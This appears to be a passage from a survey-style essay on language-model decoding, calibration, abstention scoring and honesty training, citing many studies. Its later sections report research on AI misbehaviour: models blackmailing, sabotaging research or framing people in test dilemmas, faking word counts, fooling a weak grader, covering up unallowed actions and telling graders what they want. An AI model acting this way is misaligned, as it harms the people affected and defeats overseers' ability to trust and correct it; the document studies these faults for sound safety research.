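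The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with α = 4. The last row is for the same model after Karan and Du trained it with reinforcement learning on math problems.

| Method | Competition math (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole responses | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
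| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Without any training, sharpening came close to reinforcement learning on math and science and beat it on programming. But a low temperature alone accounted for about two thirds to three quarters of the improvement over ordinary sampling. Getting the rest through sharpening took almost nine times as many tokens. Accuracy changed little once α was above 2, and an α of 4 worked best on math. Karan and Du therefore don't recommend simply maximizing probability.

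Later work reduced the computation needed. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting and reports generating responses more than ten times as fast as the earlier method. *Power-SMC* (2026) matches or exceeds the earlier method's accuracy at up to 17.6 times the speed. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model to imitate its own sharpened responses. With a single response, the trained model scored 11.6 points higher than the original model, compared with a 12.4-point gain from choosing among 16 of the original model's responses.

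Decoding methods that consider whole responses don't always do better. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of decoding rules that exclude improbable tokens. One version rescales the remaining probabilities at each token, and the other rescales them over the complete text. Rescaling over the complete text did worse in most settings with the Pythia models tested.

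Sharpening has succeeded mainly on math, programming and science problems. A base model can fail these by sampling one wrong token in a long solution, even if it would usually get that step right. On a question about an obscure birthday, there may be no better response for sharpening to find.

### When probable responses are correct

Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. Whether a more probable response was more often correct depended on which responses they compared.

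Across different questions in the same benchmark, more probable responses were usually correct more often. This relationship was strongest for MATH500. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about things like formatting, base models' more probable responses were correct less often, but the relationship became weakly positive after post-training.

Among 32 responses to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where it was positive. Probability can still correlate with correctness across different questions, because a model may give higher probabilities to all its responses to an easy question than to any of its responses to a hard one. Among responses to one question, length and wording may affect probability more than correctness does. Probability was more informative on questions that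 the model usually answered correctly.

A decoding method chooses among responses to the same question, so the second comparison matters more here. Zenn and Geiping found that changing a method's settings nearly always made its responses more probable, but lowered their accuracy about as often as it raised it. No method reliably beat sampling at a temperature of 0.25, even when the researchers chose each method's best setting after seeing the results.

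The study's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, is more favorable to sharpening. Zenn and Geiping report there that methods that sharpen whole responses often produce text that is both more probable and more accurate than low-temperature sampling does, while methods that search for the single most probable response often produce text that is more probable but less accurate. These claims are about what often happens, so they are compatible with the finding that no method wins reliably. On MATH500, for example, voting on sharpened responses mostly did better than ordinary voting, but it did worse on GPQA and MMLU.

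The study used models with at most 8 billion parameters, limited responses to 3,072 tokens and ran the main tests without extended reasoning, so its results may not carry over to today's strongest models. It also measured the probability of complete responses. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated, but they measured how often an answer appears in any wording, so the two results don't conflict.

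### Temperature in current models

Developers can still lower the temperature on some current commercial models. OpenAI lets them set it on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna if they turn reasoning off. With reasoning on, they must remove the temperature setting and can't request the probabilities of the output tokens. Anthropic tells developers using Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out the temperature and two related settings, top-p and top-k, which exclude improbable tokens.

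For an earlier model in that series, the temperature must be 1 or left unset and top-p must be at least 0.99, according to Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5*. At each step, this top-p setting excludes only the least probable tokens, which together hold no more than about 1% of the probability. Developers therefore can't make this model favor its most probable tokens much more than it already does. They can still ask a question several times and take the most common answer, but they have to pay for every response. People who run open-weight models themselves can choose any temperature.

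Temperature may matter less than expected on factual questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 knowledge questions, using two Qwen models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, and no change was statistically significant. Qwen3.6, for instance, answered 16.0% of questions completely at temperature 1 and 15.8% at temperature 0.

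If random sampling had caused most of these models' errors, temperature 0 should have helped. Most of the errors must have had another cause, such as missing knowledge or a false answer that was the most probable one. Some answers may have changed between the two settings, but the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

Results on reasoning problems are more mixed. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models barely changed. The other four got worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning, but one of these four, gpt-oss-20b, improved at higher temperatures when it used more reasoning. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a small test on math problems, models got 49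 of 156 answers right at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Temperatures above 1 can reduce accuracy much more. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 for 13 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy fell by 17 to 38 percentage points in six models and by at most 10 in the other seven. Excluding improbable tokens helped the six fragile models at 1.3. In the more robust models, it gave no improvement over plain sampling at 0.7 or 1, so improbable tokens probably caused few of their errors at those temperatures.

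## Tests of calibration and of declining to answer

Always choosing the most probable answer prevents errors from random sampling, but it also hides the model's uncertainty. Everyone who asks for the capital of Australia gets "Canberra", whether the model gives that answer a probability of 70% or 99%. A model could show its uncertainty without sampling errors by attaching a probability to its best answer ("Canberra, but I'm only about 70% sure"), or by declining to answer when the probability is too low.

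### When answering pays

Suppose an examiner gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold t.

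At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. A model that is 70% sure of Canberra should therefore decline to answer. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses only 1 point, so answering Canberra scores 0.4 points on average and the model should do so.

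Other scoring rules create the same threshold. Kalai and colleagues (2026) give 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong one. It adds that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

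A threshold also doesn't determine which answer the model considers. Suppose a calibrated model gives 70% to one of two possible answers and 30% to the other on each question. If it draws an answer at random and reports that answer's probability, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is still matching. With a threshold of 50%, it would answer only when it drew the 70% answer, so it would be right on 49% of questions and wrong on 21%. If it always considered its top answer, it would be right on 70% and wrong on 30%. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and declining scores 0, random drawing averages 0.28 points per question and always considering the top answer averages 0.40. The model should therefore choose its best answer first and then apply the threshold.

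### Penalties in benchmarks

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks state a confidence target and the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. Some human exams state such penalties, including the American Mathematics Competitions and older versions of the SAT. Earlier hallucination tests had also penalized wrong answers, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that when a test doesn't state the penalty, no single model can be best at every confidence target unless it is always right. They also want mainstream benchmarks to include the penalties, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if most other tests reward guessing.

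Their 2026 paper shows how accuracy can favor the less reliable model. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in the table, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was right slightly more often (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy in the table came from declining to answer rather than from having less knowledge.

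Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stating the penalty would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise it declines.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Same, with safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 stated | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
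| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under a one-point penalty for wrong answers. The models also declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

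Few influential benchmarks worked this way when Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten of them in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under the grading guide for the tenth, WildBench, such a reply may score lower than an answer containing factual errors. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also reported calibration error, but its main score was accuracy. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a later example of a penalty, a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Anthropic reported that score for its own model, and the review doesn't show how many public benchmarks have added penalties since.

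The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined also leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess Canberra". And the right penalty for an error depends on the situation, since a wrong elevator capacity can do more harm than a wrong acronym.

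### Reacting to the wording instead of the threshold

A model that declines more often under a stated penalty may be reacting only to the words "I don't know". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points.

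Without the line, the higher threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points. One version made contradictory decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. On average, the models were only 6 points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

Moon tested whether these models failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. The models were given a proposed answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Even a model that responded gradually around the right thresholds would have scored about 0.22.

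Larger models respond more, but not accurately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave models questions with four options and told them to choose a fifth, asking another model for help, if their confidence was below a threshold. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model with a 10% threshold should never ask for help. According to Moon, GPT-4o asked for help on 47% of questions at that threshold.

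*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) raised the penalty much further, to as much as 100 points, which makes guessing worthwhile only above about 99% confidence. According to Moon, stated penalties only partly changed the models' behavior. Moon also reports that in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), abstention hardly changed with the penalty, but the models' scores improved when a threshold was applied afterward to their stated confidence to decide when they should abstain.

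This suggests leaving the comparison to ordinary software. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its answer was correct, using questions with known answers to adjust the resulting probability, and accepting only answers whose adjusted probability was above the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold never increases the share of questions answered. When the adjustment was based on the test questions, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than that line at 75%, because the adjusted probabilities didn't fit the new questions.

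### Measuring stated confidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and calculate

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. For example, suppose a model states 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 45 are right (75%), and 50% confidence in 40 answers, of which 20 are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so its stated confidence is off by 9 percentage points on average.

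*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), introduced two other ways to measure a model's confidence. For P(True), researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model gives to the word "True". For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to predict, before the model proposes an answer, the chance that it can answer the question.

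Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number, and models tend to overstate it. Kalai and colleagues note that in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, while all reported accuracies were below 30%.

However, a model can have a low calibration error even when its stated confidence is of little use. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of questions. One states 60% confidence every time. The other states 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the rest, and is right at those rates. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first model's confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. At a threshold of 75%, the first model declines every question and scores 0, while the second answers half of them and averages 0.3 points across all questions.

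The first model also has a worse Brier score, 0.24 compared with 0.15 for the second (lower is better). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the first model, no better than chance, and 0.81 for the second.

Kalai and colleagues give an even more extreme example. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time also has a calibration error of zero, even though someone who ignores the stated confidence gets only false answers.

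### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. Its reward is

1 if right, 0 if wrong, minus (q − 1)² if right, or q² if wrong

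If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The best confidence to state is therefore q = p, which gives a reward of p². Since p² is larger for more probable answers, the model should also give its most probable answer. In the 70/30 case, answering Canberra with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.09 for Sydney with 30% confidence.

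The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues also show that log loss can't replace the Brier score here, because its penalty has no limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

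The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, math and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
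|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a separate model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward lowered accuracy by about 1 point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On math problems, a separately trained model was almost as accurate as one trained with the ordinary reward (72.7% against 72.9%), and its calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

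On other tests, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and when the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. HotpotQA may make calibration unusually easy to learn, because a missing paragraph is a visible sign that the model may be unable to answer. Even on HotpotQA, the AUROC was only 0.69, so confidence distinguished right from wrong answers much less well than the tiny calibration error might suggest.

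Damani and colleagues found that voting among sampled answers was more accurate when each answer was weighted by its stated confidence than when all answers counted equally. Weighting answers by the probability of their text was less effective.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also learn to decline without stating its confidence as a number. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. They compared this with a reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

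Both versions sample several responses to each question and make the ones with above-average rewards more probable. If some responses are wrong and the rest decline, a reward that treats them all as wrong doesn't make declining more probable. With three reward levels, declining earns an above-average reward in this case and becomes more probable. But if one response is right, declining may fall below the average and become less probable.

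The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it answered without looking anything up. The last column is the share it got right of the questions it didn't decline.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| "I don't know" counts as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
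| "I don't know" earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

Errors fell by more than half, while right answers fell by about 1 percentage point. The effect was similar in a Qwen model, where errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. But on the hardest of the four sets, the trained Llama model answered about a quarter of the questions and got only a third of those right. With a threshold of 50%, it should have declined more of them. It had trained on only one of the sets, and what it learned about when to answer transferred imperfectly to the others.

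Training a model to decline can also make it decline questions it could answer before. In a method called R-Tuning, researchers sampled 256 responses to each training question and taught the model to say "I don't know" if none were right. On grade-school math problems, the resulting Llama model declined 91% of the time and solved 2%, while the original model had solved 83%. The model trained with three reward levels solved 85% and declined 3%.

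Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for declining. If that reward is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *a*, which means when the probability of being correct, *p*, is above (1 + *a*)/2.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
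| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

These figures are for one set of questions, with access to search results. The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for declining is best, but their main score also gives 0 for declining. If declining earned half a point in the final test too, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 points per hundred questions, against 49.2 for the model trained with 0. The best reward therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

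A fixed reward trains a model for only one threshold. Earlier attempts to train a single model to follow any threshold stated in the prompt had largely failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason. The common training method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses are wrong and four decline to answer, which earns 0. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong responses get −1 and the others get +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the division again gives −1 and +1 and removes the difference between the two penalties.

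He and colleagues dropped the division. Because very large penalties could then make training unstable, they gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than declining. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained with TruthRL's fixed reward barely changed its behavior.

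This is good evidence that one model can learn to respond to a stated threshold. But 81% is well short of the 90% target, so stating a target in the prompt does not yet guarantee that the model will meet it. For comparison, He and colleagues also trained models with the reward from Damani and colleagues. The two methods produced about equally good calibration at 4 billion parameters, but at 30 billion He and colleagues' method led to less overconfidence.

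Results like these also depend on what counts as declining. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which studies Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models, distinguishes replies that decline to answer from replies that claim a question is unanswerable. Such a claim is false if the question has an answer.

### Comparing a claim as fact and as falsehood

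Researchers can also estimate confidence without asking the model for a number or training it. Because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and wording, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, calculate the probability of the same claim twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual statements. The difference between the two log probabilities is their measure of factual evidence:

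evidence = log P(claim | factual) − log P(claim | non-factual)

If unusual wording makes a claim improbable in both cases, the effect largely cancels out. They add the prior log odds that the claim is true to the evidence, then convert the total to a probability. They also average over five wordings of the descriptions and adjust for length.

They tested this on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, with 12 pairs of base and post-trained models of up to 14 billion parameters. The average calibration error was 0.115, the lowest among the ten methods they compared. The average AUROC was 0.689, about the same as the 0.694 for the best alternative, a version of P(True).

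The low average calibration error comes mainly from Hindi and Thai, where the error was about 0.06. In those languages, the AUROC was only 0.58 and 0.60, and the Brier score was close to the 0.25 that a model would get by stating 50% every time. In the other six languages, a simpler measure based on the probability of the statement had a lower calibration error. The new method distinguished true from false statements much better in English, with an AUROC of 0.78, but its calibration error was higher there than in Hindi or Thai. Post-training similarly reduced the method's calibration error from 0.140 to 0.088, but also reduced its AUROC from 0.736 to 0.652.

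The result also depends on the assumed share of false claims. If the evidence favors a claim by 4 to 1 and half of all claims are false, the probability that it is true is 80%. If 90% of claims are false, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements but kept assuming an even split, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 in the most extreme case. Using the correct share reduced the error to as little as 0.04 without changing the ranking of the claims. Outside a test, people seldom know that share. The method may also fail on popular myths, because writers often present them as facts. In addition, these tests used mostly short, simple statements.

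## Tests of training models to answer honestly

If most of a model's sources name Sydney as Australia's capital, a lower temperature makes the mistake more common, and declining to answer avoids the mistake without correcting it. Rewarding the answer "Canberra" during training can make it the most probable one. This depends on the grader, a person or program, having the right answer, and on the model applying what it learned to questions that nobody graded.

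### How rewards change the 70/30 example

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. A model that answers Canberra with probability q earns q points on average. With more possible answers, the average reward is

Σ qᵢrᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability of answer i and rᵢ is its reward. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so every percentage point that moves from Sydney to Canberra adds the same amount. The average keeps rising until the best-rewarded answer has all the probability. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest at 70%.

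A model can become a maximizer in this way without learning new facts. If a calibrated model assigns 70% probability to an answer and can't tell when that answer is wrong, it gets the most reward by giving it every time, which raises its accuracy from 58% to 70%.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the starting probability of answer i and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, rᵢ − β ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability toward the first would improve the total. Solving for qᵢ gives

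qᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

An answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e², or about 7.39. If the grader rewards only Canberra, its weight becomes 0.7 × 7.39 = 5.17 while Sydney's stays at 0.3, which gives Canberra 94.5% of the probability. If the grader mistakenly marks Sydney as correct instead, Sydney's weight becomes 2.22 and Canberra's probability drops to 24%.

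| β | Canberra starts at 70%, grader rewards Canberra | Canberra starts at 70%, grader rewards Sydney | Canberra starts at 30%, grader rewards Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The last column shows that a reward can make the less likely answer the more likely one, which decoding can't do. A reward adds a fixed amount to the log odds between two answers, whereas lowering the temperature multiplies the log odds and so increases the existing lead. When Canberra starts at 30%, rewarding it with β = 0.5 raises it to 76%, while a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to 16%.

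These figures are the ideal result for a question that the grader marks. Nobody can mark every question in advance, and a model can't work out when an unknown person was born from learning that Canberra is right.

### Training on facts

Checking long answers by hand is slow because each may contain dozens of claims. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) instead scored responses automatically, either by checking them against outside sources or by using a model's confidence. These scores were used to rank pairs of responses. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the higher-scoring response in each pair more probable relative to the other.

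DPO uses the formula above in reverse. If training multiplies the odds between two responses by some factor, the implied difference in their rewards is β times the logarithm of that factor. When the probability of Canberra rises from 70% to 94.5%, its odds rise by a factor of 7.39, and 0.5 × ln 7.39 gives the 1-point difference in reward. DPO can therefore learn from the pairs without a separate model to predict rewards.

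The trained model was Llama-2, an open model from Meta. On topics outside the training data, this training led to a significantly higher share of correct claims than ordinary preference training or decoding methods designed to improve accuracy.

Rewarding a model for claims it is already confident about may mainly teach it to give the answer it considers most likely, and would reinforce a myth that it confidently repeats. Scoring claims against outside sources can reward a true claim that the model considers unlikely, if the sources are right.

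The share of correct claims can also rise because a model says less. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, 14 of them correct, and after training writes one with only 8 claims, 7 of them correct. The share of correct claims rises from 70% to 87.5% and the number of errors falls from six to one, but the reader gets half as many true facts. Similarly, a Llama model trained with TruthRL, a newer method, gave far fewer wrong answers to short questions but declined to answer nearly half of them.

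Training on true statements doesn't always make a model more accurate. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that finetuning a model on questions and answers about facts it already knew well significantly improved its accuracy, while finetuning it on facts it had barely learned made it miss questions it could otherwise have answered. All the examples were factual, so false training data can't explain the difference.

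Anthropic saw something similar when teaching Claude about its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on documents with training on chats in which an assistant gave the same information in answer to questions. Models trained on documents recalled the facts better and hallucinated less. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when the assistant in a chat confidently states facts the model hasn't learned, the model is in effect trained on an example of making things up. They haven't tested this explanation, but it would also account for the harm from poorly learned facts. If it is right, developers should teach new facts through documents and use question-and-answer training mainly for facts the model has already learned.

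### Admitting faults in a separate report

A single reward for an answer usually combines correctness with style, helpfulness and safety, so a model may get a higher reward by hiding a fault than by admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this conflict. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

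A separate reward model scores only the confession, and only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test and admits it earns a higher confession reward without lowering the reward for its answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

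OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke faults, including hallucination and breaking instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its faults that it hid or missed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them half of the time, and 22% if it broke them a fifth of the time.

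In a second experiment, a weak grader that the model could fool scored both the main answers and the confessions. During training, the main answers got worse while the grader rated them higher. The confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI thinks the confessions improved because a true account with evidence is easier to write than a consistent false one. The result is encouraging because real graders also make mistakes, but the experiments used little data and computation.

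Confessions don't prevent errors. A model that repeats a myth because it has learned nothing else can't report the error, and OpenAI found that nearly all the cases that confessions missed came from unclear instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't detected. Confessions should help more when the model has better information than its answer reflects. For example, a model that assigns 70% probability to Canberra as Australia's capital but samples "Sydney" could flag the answer as doubtful in its confession. OpenAI's post doesn't report a test of that case.

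### How far honesty training carries over

Much of the evidence on whether good behavior spreads to new situations comes from tests of ethics rather than factual questions. Kutasov and colleagues used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, which reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

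The researchers then generated better examples by adding instructions to the prompt, such as a statement that the assistant is deeply opposed to deception. They removed these instructions before training the model on the resulting responses, which more often explained the ethical reasons for a decision.

| Added training data | Approximate size | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
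| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with better reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, so these conversations look quite different from the test. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data with dilemmas like those in the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehavior on separate audits.

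The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehavior was 19%.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of these texts resembled the test, so the model can't have improved by memorizing the correct response. In a related experiment, the advantage of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

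Good behavior may also depend on which character the model is playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. An honest assistant could similarly become less honest when a prompt suggests a different kind of writer, as the buggy code examples did to Codex.

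In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, one at a time. An agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and measured the result on public benchmarks, while trying to preserve the model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

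These results show that training against deception can carry over to other tests of deception, but not that it makes a model less likely to repeat a popular myth. A model can pass a deception test by stating what it has learned, even if that is false.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Checking for such problems is getting harder because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

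The disagreement with Kutasov and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they too found that the gains from training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't carry over to separate audits. They also say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they haven't tested. How a company trains a model seems to matter more than whether it trains for honesty at all.

### Learning what the grader wants

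A grader who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital can teach a model that mistake. Training may also teach a more general habit of working out what answer the grader wants and giving it. A model with this habit would say "Canberra" to a well-informed grader and "Sydney" to a misinformed one. If every grader is well informed, nobody could tell this model from one that tries to give the true answer.

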